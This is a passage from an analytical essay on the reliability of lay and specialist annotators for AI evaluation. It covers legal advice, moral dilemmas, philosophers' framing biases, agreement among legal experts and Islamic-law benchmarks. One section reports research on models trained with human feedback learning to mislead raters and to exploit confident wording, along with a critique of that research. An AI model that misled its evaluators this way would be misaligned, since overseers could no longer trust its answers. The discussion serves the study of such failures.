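| 1 | 50 | Hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1 | 50 | Shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2 | 78 | Hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

Participants were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers' when the source was hidden, and the second experiment repeated the result. The difference was no longer significant when participants could see the source. The label restored the credential, one of Goldman's signs, and the group that saw it rated the lawyers' advice about half a point higher. Schneiders and colleagues suspect that some participants thought they ought to trust a lawyer more.

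In the third experiment, 110 other people guessed whether a lawyer or a model had written each text. They could sometimes tell the difference, but not reliably. Given one text of each kind, they would have ranked the lawyer's as more lawyer-like 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

These results concern participants' willingness to act on the advice. The researchers did not check whether the advice was correct, so the ratings can't show whether participants preferred better or worse advice. Participants would have found it hard to tell which advice was correct. In one question, a user writes that their father received a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". The model's answer keeps that name and describes an offence of obstructing the road. The lawyer presumes that the user means section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which deals with breaches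 of traffic orders. These are different offences, and nothing in either answer would tell a lay reader which one the ticket refers to. The lawyer uses "I presume" to warn that the question may contain a mistake, but the phrase can easily sound like doubt about the law.

The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words to their 170, so length does not explain the preference, although it swayed raters in other studies. The model's prose was harder to read by a standard formula based on long words and long sentences. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they did not test this. The result may also partly reflect the particular lawyers, who worked unpaid and rarely give advice in a single paragraph.

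In the study, lay people judged advice from two kinds of author, but no lawyers judged it. Yang and colleagues asked 51 lawyers to compare pieces of legal work but included no lay judges. Neither experiment can show whether lay people and lawyers would choose the same answer.

### Moral advice from a columnist, students and a model

Research on moral advice has often used one specialist, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who writes The Ethicist column for the *New York Times*. Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people recruited online to rate advice from Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the raters found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports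 that the raters saw no significant difference in nuance, and that the model used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which might account for part of its lead.

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) describes a related experiment with no specialist authors. The researchers gave 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course ten short descriptions of bad behaviour, from armed robbery to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, and asked them to explain why each act was or was not wrong. They picked the best explanation for each act and paired it with one written by GPT-4. A sample of 286 American adults, who did not know that a computer had written any of the explanations, then compared the paired explanations on ten qualities.

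The raters favoured GPT-4 on seven of the questions, including those about intelligence, fairness, trustworthiness and agreement. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The preference was consistent but modest. On "which response do you agree with more?", the typical rater scored 2 in GPT-4's favour, where 10 would mean choosing the same author every time. After the researchers revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, four-fifths of the raters identified it more than half the time. About 70% said they recognised it by its word choice, and as many said by its length.

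GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer, and Aharoni and colleagues accept that raters may infer quality from wording. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the model's advantage to style. Students at the start of their first philosophy course wrote the competing passages, so the result is also little evidence of whether lay people prefer a model or a specialist.

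*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of judges. The researchers took 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column that were too recent to be in GPT-4's training data, and gave the model one of his replies as a guide to style. Lay people, business students and a panel of ethics experts (academics, four pastors and a rabbi) judged the advice without knowing its source. Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness, and others chose the more useful of two.

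| Judges | Share of choices for GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|
| Lay people recruited online | 59.6% |
| Business students | 51.3% |
| Ethics experts | 55.5% |

Only the lay people's preference was statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues conclude that experts find the model's advice as valuable as Appiah's, but only 11 experts made these choices. The uncertainty range for how often experts preferred the model, converted from odds, is roughly 34% to 75%. The experts could therefore have shared the lay preference, had none, or clearly favoured Appiah. The study does make it unlikely that nearly all specialists would reject what lay people like.

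A second experiment with 642 lay people tested the effect of labelling advice with its source. Participants who saw both pieces of advice without their sources chose the model's 53.7% of the time. When the same texts were shown with their sources, the figure fell to 46.8%. As with the lawyers' advice, the human expert did better when the source was named. A third group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather hear from a human expert or an AI. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. This figure is harder to compare with the others because the third group was asked whom they would rather hear from, while the other groups were asked which text was more useful.

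### What "better moral advice" measures

In one of Aharoni and colleagues' pairs, a man holds a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student calls the act wrong because the man hurt an innocent person and meant to from the start. GPT-4's passage also calls it wrong, and refers to the passer-by's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Since the verdict is the same in both passages, a rater who prefers one must be responding to the reasons or to how they are worded. The rater's choice is therefore largely an answer to the presentation question.

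The dilemmas in The Ethicist are harder, and two advisers may give different advice. When they do, a lay person who rates one piece of advice as "more moral" is partly reporting agreement with it. Terwiesch told Scientific American that the appeal of a model's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery, and Meincke and colleagues list this among the limits of their study. They also noticed that in four dilemmas, people who had read both pieces of advice favoured the AI less than people who had read neither. In those four, Appiah said plainly what to do, while the model's advice was more abstract. Raters may value directness in an adviser, which is separate from whether the advice is right.

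Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist interviewed by Scientific American, objects to the whole method. He argues that an evaluator who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about at length, and he sees no reason to treat the crowd's average as more reliable than Appiah's judgment. A defender of lay raters could reply that ethics has no answer key and that a philosopher's training gives no authority over other people's consciences. But without an answer key, high ratings from lay people can't show that a model has reached expert level in moral reasoning either, only that the raters liked its advice.

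Specialists can still contribute on evaluative questions without having the final word. They can point out that advice overlooks someone the decision affects, or relies on an assumption the letter writer would reject. A lay reader may not notice the problem but could well change their mind on hearing of it. An experiment could test this by letting lay people read specialists' criticisms of both answers before choosing again. If their preferences changed, their first choices had rested partly on missing the problem.

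Replacing the crowd with a single ethicist, such as Appiah, would create a different problem, because the model would learn to predict that one person's judgments. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's rulings on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. The ethicist scored each possible response on four duties and said which response was right. Because the program needed one definite answer per case, it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, and at best it approximated its trainer's judgment.

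### Confidence as a substitute for accuracy

Researchers can check whether style misleads raters on factual questions, because those questions have right answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this with news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, and another checked it for ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less.

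To check that the crowdworkers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed a text that answered a different request, and workers rated it below the other text more than 97% of the time. However, they also marked these texts as containing more factual errors, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers form a general impression first and then find faults to match. In the same way, a lay annotator who dislikes the tone of an answer about the sacraments could come to doubt its doctrine.

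To test the effect of confidence, the researchers told models to write either with authority or with caution and uncertainty. They also checked a sample of 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rate. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the writing was assertive. They found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

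Across all the texts, assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This figure is ambiguous on its own, since good answers may also strike people as more assertive. The experiment with cautious and confident instructions is better evidence, although the people who supplied the "expert" labels had also designed the study. Complex language was a less misleading cue. The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers, and the crowdworkers' error counts barely changed with complexity. So the lay participants who may have trusted complex legal prose were not necessarily relying on a bad cue, though nobody has checked whether this pattern holds for law.

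When checking a claim takes effort or knowledge that raters lack, they judge it by something easier to see that often goes with accuracy, such as confidence. A model that learns from those judgments can then improve its scores by producing more of that feature, which makes the feature a less reliable sign of accuracy. Raters are especially likely to have trouble checking claims about doctrine, because a confident false sentence about what a church teaches looks no different from a confident true one.

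Hosking and colleagues had only preliminary evidence for the last step. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2, a Meta model trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models they tested. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported a much stronger result in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on reading questions and programming tasks, then gave people a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. Training did not make the models more accurate, but people's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs.

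In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind that result and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. The original design also differed from ordinary preference training. Chandna and colleagues report that the reward in the programming task came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem, with no human judgment involved.

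They accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead the people who approve. It is now uncertain how strongly standard training has this effect, and the figures of 24.1% and 18.3% are no longer a good guide. The finding that confident wording hides errors from crowdworkers does not depend on those experiments.

### Near and deep expertise

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied how specialized annotators' knowledge has to be, using AI tools that search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. Their five annotators had advanced degrees, four of them in computer science. On questions drawn at random from computer science, two annotators agreed on which of two reports was better, or that the reports were tied, only 55% of the time. Many of the disagreements were mild, and agreement rises to 83% if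 half credit goes to cases where one annotator called a tie and the other did not.

The researchers then varied how well the annotators knew the subject. As near-experts, the annotators chose questions in or near their own fields. As deep experts, they wrote new questions on topics they knew very well, usually from their own research, and judged the reports that answered them. A model judge scored the same reports.

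| | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model judge on the better report | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Agreement with the model judge on which passages were relevant | 43.3% | 54.7% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that a model judge can substitute for a near-expert but not yet for a deep expert. Overall, the model agreed with near-experts on 39 of 60 pairs and with deep experts on 43 of 75, a gap that chance could easily produce. The two groups of questions also differed, and agreement on relevance was higher with the deep experts.

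In a follow-up, the researchers returned to cases where an annotator and the model judge had disagreed about relevance, and showed the annotator the model's reasons. Near-experts and deep experts insisted on their own verdict about equally often, in 15–17% of cases. In the remaining cases, near-experts more often gave way to the model, whereas deep experts tended to say that either view was defensible. Partial knowledge seems to have made people easier to persuade. If this holds generally, lay annotators who read a model's explanation before labelling may adopt its view even more readily, though the study did not include any lay annotators.

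A religious specialist can know one question in depth and the next only moderately well. A Baptist minister may have studied believers' baptism for decades but know Catholic teaching on the sacraments from a single course. To check an answer that compares the two, a developer would need either two experts, each checking one half, or one person with unusually broad training. Readers cannot tell from a label such as "reviewed by clergy" which of these the developer had.

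Goldman defines expertise in a strong and a weak sense. In the strong sense, an expert holds many true beliefs about a field's main questions. In the weak sense, an expert knows the evidence and what the leading people in the field think of it. The priest and the minister can both be experts in the weak sense, but on whether the boyfriend's baptism was real, each would have to deny that the other is an expert in the strong sense. A developer can therefore recruit experts in the weak sense without taking sides, but to recruit experts in the strong sense it first has to decide which side is right.

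### What lay raters can judge

Specialists cost more and work slowly. Hwang and colleagues' annotators needed 45–50 minutes to compare three reports, while the lay people who read legal advice spent well under a minute on each paragraph. Some of the apparent difference between lay and specialist judgment in such studies could therefore come from how much time each group spent.

Lay people are also the right judges for some purposes. A theologian's opinion is poor evidence of whether ordinary users will understand an explanation of infant baptism or find it kind. Hwang and colleagues similarly advise using deep experts where a measure depends on fine detail, and near-experts where a model judge is meant to imitate a general user, because a deep expert's standards may differ from that user's. Lay raters are also reliable on visible faults. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had an agreement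 coefficient of 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal, compared with 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

Pooling many lay labels can make up for weak individual judgment, as the jury theorem promises for voters who are independent and right more often than not. Goldman's analysis of agreement shows how much depends on independence. Let $H$ be the claim that an answer is correct, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two raters each accepting it. The strength of their joint evidence is

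$$\frac{P(X \wedge Y \mid H)}{P(X \wedge Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X \wedge H)}{P(Y \mid X \wedge \neg H)}$$

Suppose a lay rater accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. Correct answers are then twice as likely to be accepted as incorrect ones, so the rater's acceptance raises an even chance that an answer is correct to 67%. If a second rater is just as good and judges independently, that rater's acceptance raises the chance to 80%. But if both raters accept whatever sounds confident, the second will accept every answer that the first accepts, true or false. The chance then stays at 67%, however many such raters the developer adds.

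Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that agreement between people who are not independent can still count as evidence, and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. This reply has some merit, since followers may have shown good judgment in choosing whom to follow. It applies less well to lay annotators who respond to the same confident tone, because they did not choose that tone for its reliability.

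A thousand Catholics who learned about baptism from the same catechism provide little more evidence that the teaching is true than one of them would. But relying on the catechism is how a person gets the answer right about what the Church teaches, so a crowd that has read the relevant page may do well on a doctrinal question.

With the page, a lay annotator can check a statement that would otherwise be esoteric in Goldman's terms. Someone still has to pick the right page, know whether a later ruling has changed it, and say how it applies in cases such as when nobody remembers what words the minister used. A specialist can do this once for each point of doctrine, and lay annotators can then check the many answers that mention it.

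## How far specialists agree with one another

Lay annotators can rely on a specialist's choice of page only if another competent specialist would have chosen the same page and read it the same way. Several research teams have measured how often lawyers agree on such judgments. Their results range from strong agreement to almost none, largely because the teams asked very different questions.

### Marking law exams

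Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built the legal benchmark *LEXAM* from 340 exams set at the University of Zurich. Before letting model judges mark the long answers, they asked three legal experts to mark 50 answers independently, from 0 to 10. All three had a Swiss master's degree in law and had finished or begun a doctorate. Between pairs of experts, the marks had an average correlation of 0.70 and differed by an average of 1.95 points. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.49.

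The correlation is higher because it ignores how strict each marker is. With the squared penalty that Fan and colleagues used, weighted kappa can be written as

$$\kappa_w = \frac{2\,r\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two experts' average marks, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of their marks. If two experts have the same average and the same spread, $\kappa_w$ equals $r$. With equal spreads, their averages would have to differ by about 0.9 standard deviations to bring 0.70 down to 0.49. The experts agreed better on which answers were stronger than on what mark an answer deserved.

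An expert's strictness does not affect a preference label, since a harsh marker and a lenient one can still choose the same answer. But if marks follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.70 between two experts' marks means they would rank two randomly chosen answers in the same order only about 75% of the time. OpenAI's contractors agreed on 73% of their comparisons, which mostly involved everyday tasks. The tasks are too different to compare these figures directly, but legal training clearly did not make the experts interchangeable.

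Fan and colleagues then compared each expert with a panel of three AI models, taking the lowest of the models' marks as the panel's mark. The panel came closer than the expert to the average of the other two experts on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, and the researchers conclude that it can replace human markers. But this comparison favours a marker of middling strictness, even one with no more legal knowledge than the experts. Suppose the experts give an answer 4, 6 and 8, and the panel gives it 6. When the panel is compared with the harshest or the most lenient expert, it is one point from the average of the other two, while that expert is three points away. The models and the experts also differed most on the answers that divided the experts.

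### Finding the law a French court applied

In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) collected 1,015 passages from French judgments, each paired with an article of the Civil Code, and asked whether the court had applied that article without citing it. Two legally trained members of the team judged every pair.

| | Second expert: yes | Second expert: no |
|---|---|---|
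| First expert: yes | 425 | 83 |
| First expert: no | 256 | 251 |

The two experts agreed on 66.6% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.33. The first expert said yes in 50% of cases and the second in 67%. One disputed passage described a copy of a credit agreement as only "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase that also appears in article 1361. The second expert thought the court was applying that article. The first disagreed, because consumer credit has a separate code with its own rules of proof.

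A third expert settled the 339 disputes and sided with the first in 73.5% of them, including this one. This agreement seems to reflect the third expert's tendency to answer "no", which they did in 314 of the 339 cases, rather than support for the first expert's reading of the law. These figures imply that the third expert backed the first in 240 of the 256 cases where the first had said no, but in only nine of the 83 where the first had said yes. Answering "no" to every dispute without reading it would have matched the first expert 75.5% of the time. Because the third expert rarely said yes, the final label is "yes" almost only where both original experts had said yes.

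Floro and colleagues found that their best classifier wrongly reported an implicit citation in 66 cases, including 45 where the two original experts had disagreed. Among pairs with a final label of "no", the only ones where this mistake is possible, the error rate was 14.3% on disputed pairs and 8.4% on agreed ones. Disputed pairs make up 56% of that group, compared with a third of all pairs, which partly explains why they account for so many of the errors. Most of the other classifiers showed a significant difference in the same direction, so the link is real but modest. In all 45 disputed cases, one of the original experts had also said yes, and the classifier counts as wrong only because a third expert said no.

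The sample was deliberately hard. It contained only pairs that OpenAI's o3 model had flagged as likely implicit citations, so it had few obvious negatives. When the same experts judged 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, the first two agreed on 98. Kappa for those 100 pairs is still zero, because the first expert answered "no" every time, so chance alone would give 98% agreement. Neither 66.6% nor 98% is a general rate of agreement among French lawyers. Floro and colleagues suggest that many disputes fall in what Hart called the penumbra of a rule.

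### Scoring against a judgment or against a sense of meaning

Licensed Korean lawyers agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 in a study by Lee, On and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. To build the study's dataset, LEGIT, the researchers used an AI model to turn court judgments into lists of issues, each with the court's conclusion. In a dispute over life insurance, for example, one issue is whether an external event caused the death. Two groups of lawyers read AI predictions of the outcome of 44 cases and checked whether each prediction raised the listed issues and reached the court's conclusions. Half of the score depended on predicting the court's final order.

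The lawyers did not have to say whether the court was right. The researchers had also left out cases in which the law gives the judge a choice, such as a prison term anywhere between six months and two years. The lawyers were answering a doctrinal question on which there was a single authority, and they could see that authority's answer. Their high agreement therefore does not show that they would have agreed on the outcome without the judgment.

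In *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), five law students in Quebec scored from 1 to 10 how well GPT-4 had preserved the legal meaning of 297 passages from insurance forms when it simplified them. Replacing one word can change what a policy covers. In Quebec law, for example, a bicycle is a "vehicle" but not an "automobile". The students saw each passage without the rest of the contract, and their agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.10.

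Part of the disagreement may come from the scale. A student first decided whether the simplification was accurate (7–10), seemed imprecise (2–6) or was off-track (1), then took a point off the top of that range for each error. Two students who found the same single error could give 9 and 5 if they chose different ranges. Three of the five students usually scored alike and often gave full marks, while the other two were stricter and gave more scores of 1.

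Beauchemin and colleagues think this split reflects the complexity of the task, and they averaged the scores. If three students give 10 and two give 1, the average is 6.4, which is close to "seems imprecise", a judgment none of the five made. A model trained on such averages learns to give middling scores that neither group would defend.

| Who judged | What they judged | Agreement coefficient |
|---|---|---|
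| Korean lawyers | Whether an answer matches a court's findings | 0.87 |
| Swiss-trained legal experts | What mark an exam answer deserves | 0.49 |
| French legal experts | Whether a court applied an article it did not cite | 0.33 |
| Quebec law students | How well a simplification keeps the legal meaning | 0.10 |

The rows use different kinds of coefficients and cases of different difficulty, so the gaps between them mean little. A simple explanation for their order may be that specialists agree less when they have to decide more of the standard for themselves.

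### The order in which philosophers see a case

Ethics has no court whose judgment could serve as the standard. But if moral philosophers are better judges than other people, irrelevant details should at least influence them less. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of two cases affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other groups' verdicts.

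Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed this up with a study designed to give philosophers every chance to do better, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all with doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants read two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. The other version was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path.

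Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. One would save a known number of people, and the other was a gamble with the same expected result. The researchers described the outcomes either as people who would "be saved" or as people who would "die".

| Who gave which verdict | One presentation | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics specialists who rated the two trolley cases the same | 26% (Switch first) | 56% (Switch second) |
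| Other philosophers who rated them the same | 42% (Switch first) | 52% (Switch second) |
| Philosophers who chose the gamble | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Other academics who chose the gamble | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

The larger shift among the ethics specialists could be due to chance. Half of all participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others over the trolley cases, but the effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had stable opinions on the issue.

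Each specialist saw the cases in only one order, so the researchers could not observe anyone changing their answer. But they assigned the order at random, so if 26% of one group and 56% of the other rate the cases the same, at least 30% of the specialists would have answered differently had they seen the other order. With 99 specialists, that minimum could plausibly be from about 12% to 48%.

One defense of philosophers is that the order of the cases may be relevant to a reasonable person. Participants judged Switch about a point worse on a seven-point scale when it came second, while Push changed by only 0.3 points. Someone who has just condemned Push may judge Switch more harshly to be consistent. Consistency is a respectable aim, but the verdict would still depend on which case came first.

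Another reply, from the psychologist David Mandel, is that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have the same effect when the case comes second. Instead, second answers moved towards those that people gave under the opposite wording. They accept that some other rational explanation may exist.

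Philosophers' views on general principles may also be steadier than their verdicts on cases. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means to save others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, so the order effect did not recur. However, only 66 philosophers both took the version closest to the original experiment and did not already know of such research, which is too few for a good test.

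### Is there such a thing as moral expertise?

Philosophers who rely on intuitions about imagined cases often defend the practice by analogy with law or mathematics, where nobody would dismiss specialists because untrained people make mistakes. According to Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), this defence has to show that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are also less affected by irrelevant factors.

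Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested whether philosophers are less susceptible than lay people to five known biases. In one scenario, a man can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Lay people's answers depended significantly on whether the question mentioned the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, but philosophers' answers did not. Philosophers were significantly affected, however, in a version of the disaster problem. Over all five scenarios, the effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but chance could explain the difference. In reply to a reader, the researchers' side also accepted that the lay effect in the shark case would no longer be significant after a correction for testing five scenarios.

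Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may have an advantage in some cases, but that nobody can tell which ones by reflection alone. This is a much weaker conclusion than the analogy with mathematics would lead one to expect. One plausible reason is that philosophers who misjudge a dilemma get no feedback comparable to that of a chess player, who loses the game after misjudging a position and can learn from it. Some sceptics go further and doubt that moral intuitions are evidence of moral truth at all. They think thought experiments only reveal what a person is already committed to. Horvath and Wiegmann reply that bias would still be a problem, because it can hide people's own commitments from them.

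There is also a good argument for moral philosophers' expertise, since verdicts on unusual cases are a small part of what they do. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did better than others on short problems with tempting wrong answers, and in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than comparison groups did. A person can be good at finding what bears on a decision and at seeing where an argument fails, yet react inconsistently to unusual cases such as those about runaway boxcars.

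The experiments give no reason to doubt that ethicists have what Goldman calls weak expertise, meaning that they know the arguments in their field. The results weaken the claim that ethicists also have strong expertise, which would mean reaching the right verdict more often, but they don't refute it, because resistance to framing is only one part of good judgment. A developer would therefore do better to ask ethicists which considerations an answer should include than which answer is right.

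### Criteria instead of verdicts

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas, takes roughly this approach. The dilemmas range from whether to eat a friend's unappealing meal to whether an AI agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, weighted from −3 to +3, and another reviewed and could edit them. The criteria cover, for example, whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations and explains how it weighs them.

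Since the dilemmas allow more than one defensible conclusion, the experts did not have to agree on a verdict. Two experts agreed well on whether answers met each criterion, with a kappa of 0.75. That figure does not measure whether another philosopher would have included the same criteria or given them the same weight. The reviewer saw the first expert's list, so the procedure does not measure how far two philosophers would agree if they started from scratch.

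To check that the criteria were neutral, the researchers had one group of experts write strong arguments for a randomly assigned conclusion in 30 dilemmas, and another group argue equally well for the opposite conclusion. The groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which did not differ significantly. This test could miss a serious bias, because even if every rubric favoured one of the two conclusions, random assignment would give each group the favoured side about half the time and the averages would still match. A better test would compare the two scores within each dilemma, and also compare arguments for the same conclusion to measure how much scores vary for other reasons.

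In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) object that many of the criteria are too narrow. The instructions asked for points that most good answers would include, whatever their line of argument. Some criteria combined demands, such as a solution both "suitable and humane". GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the criteria in the public half of the benchmark broke the rule and proposed new wording, which another model reviewed. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

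If Zhu and Lazar are right, a philosopher's rubric partly records how that philosopher personally worked through the problem. But looser criteria are easier to meet, and two small models both met 3,780 of the 4,581 rewritten criteria that carried positive weight. The rewriting may have removed some points that took expertise to notice. Several philosophers could settle which criteria are personal by independently writing rubrics for the same dilemma. A narrow criterion that most of them include is probably part of good reasoning, while one that appears only once may be a personal emphasis.

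Chiu and colleagues also wrote rubrics for 150 scenarios that ask a model to reason within one of five named theories, such as Kant's ethics or Bentham's utilitarianism. This turns an evaluative question into a doctrinal one, because a utilitarian and a Kantian can both check whether an answer applies Kant's view correctly.

### Why some specialists are harder to predict

If specialists differ, a developer might train a separate model judge for each. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried this with nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry. The experts had scored business proposals generated from patents, rating each on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They also described their backgrounds and criteria and explained some of their scores. The researchers then adapted a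 small Llama model to each expert and counted how often it gave exactly the same score as that expert.

Without any adaptation, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. Lin and colleagues conclude that experts are harder to predict the more their scoring differs from the model's default scoring. Their figures also suggest that some experts' scoring is easier to learn than others'. The model matched Expert D only 9% of the time at first, but 46% after training on a few of D's scores, the best result for any expert, so D was apparently consistent despite scoring differently from the model. Expert E started higher, at 18%, but no method raised the match above 23%. E may have been inconsistent, or may have used a standard that the model could not learn from a few examples.

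Giving a model an expert's stated criteria as well as the expert's background, rather than the background alone, lowered its accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one. Experts may rely on knowledge they cannot put into words. They also described their criteria after scoring, so some may be rationalisations. A priest's written guidelines for judging answers could likewise differ from how the priest actually judges them.

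Average accuracy also varied with the quality being judged, from 36% for technical validity to 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues explain that the easier qualities can be judged from the proposal itself, while the harder ones need outside knowledge or value judgments. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because it usually needs outside knowledge but was among the easiest, at 34%. Random guessing on a scale of up to ten points would score higher than 4%, so the model was probably wrong in a consistent way, for instance by scoring too high. The low figure therefore doesn't show that the experts' views on innovation were erratic.

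Some experts scored proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. These percentages are all multiples of one-eighth, so they could come from as few as eight scores. A one-point change would affect a pairwise comparison only when two proposals had close scores.

### Three things a specialist's label can mean

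Specialists may agree on something that lay people do not know. When they disagree, it may be because they belong to schools that give different answers, or because the same specialist answers differently on different occasions. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to record each specialist's school and ask them some questions twice.

| Situation | One specialist asked twice | Two from the same school | Two from different schools |
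|---|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Stable schools | Same answer | Same answer | Different answers |
| Individual inconsistency | Answers vary | Answers vary | Answers vary |

When specialists all know the answer to a question, a label records a fact about the subject, such as whether all Christians regard baptism as a symbol. One careful specialist is enough for most of these labels, with a second to catch mistakes.

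In fields with stable schools, such as Islamic law, a label records one school's position and is useful only if the school is named. Consulting more Catholic priests will make the Catholic label more reliable but will not bring it closer to the Baptist one.

When a specialist is inconsistent, their label depends partly on the circumstances in which they gave it, such as which case they had just read. Averaging several labels helps if the circumstances vary. If every ethicist sees Switch before Push, hiring more ethicists won't remove the order effect, so the developer has to shuffle the cases.

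Real disagreements can mix these situations. The first two French experts disagreed 339 times. Only the second said yes in 256 of these disputes, and only the first in 83. If they had applied the same standard and slipped equally often, each count would have been about 170. A lasting difference in strictness probably explains much of the gap, but only asking them the same questions again could show how many of the other disputes came from slips.

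## Religious doctrine: benchmarks and surveys of believers

Specialists in Islamic law can disagree for centuries without either side making a mistake. Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and scholars train within one of them. The schools often agree, but where they don't, an answer is correct only for a particular school. A rater who doesn't know which school the user follows then can't say which of two answers is better.

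### One funeral prayer, two rulings

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly et al., 2025) tested AI models on such rulings. Its benchmark, FiqhQA, is named after *fiqh*, Arabic for Islamic jurisprudence, and has 120 questions on subjects such as prayer, fasting and marriage. Each question has an answer for every school in both Arabic and English, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. The rulings come from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia that sets out the schools' positions. GPT-4o turned them into questions and answers, and native Arabic speakers checked the results.

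The jurists after whom the four Sunni schools of law are named disagreed about whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet Muhammad once did so for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia. Abu Hanifa and Malik considered this a special privilege of the Prophet and held that the prayer is not prescribed. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal held that it is prescribed. They argued that two authentic reports establish it and that anyone who calls it a privilege needs evidence. A Hanafi rater who prefers the answer "not prescribed" has made no mistake, but a reward model that learns from that choice will favor an answer that is wrong for Shafi'i users.

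Two answers can also use the same word to mean different things. Hanafi jurists use *wajib* in a technical sense of their own, while in the other schools it means the same as *fard*, an obligation. A lay annotator who saw the word in both answers could think that they agree. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that their marking instructions did not allow for such distinctions.

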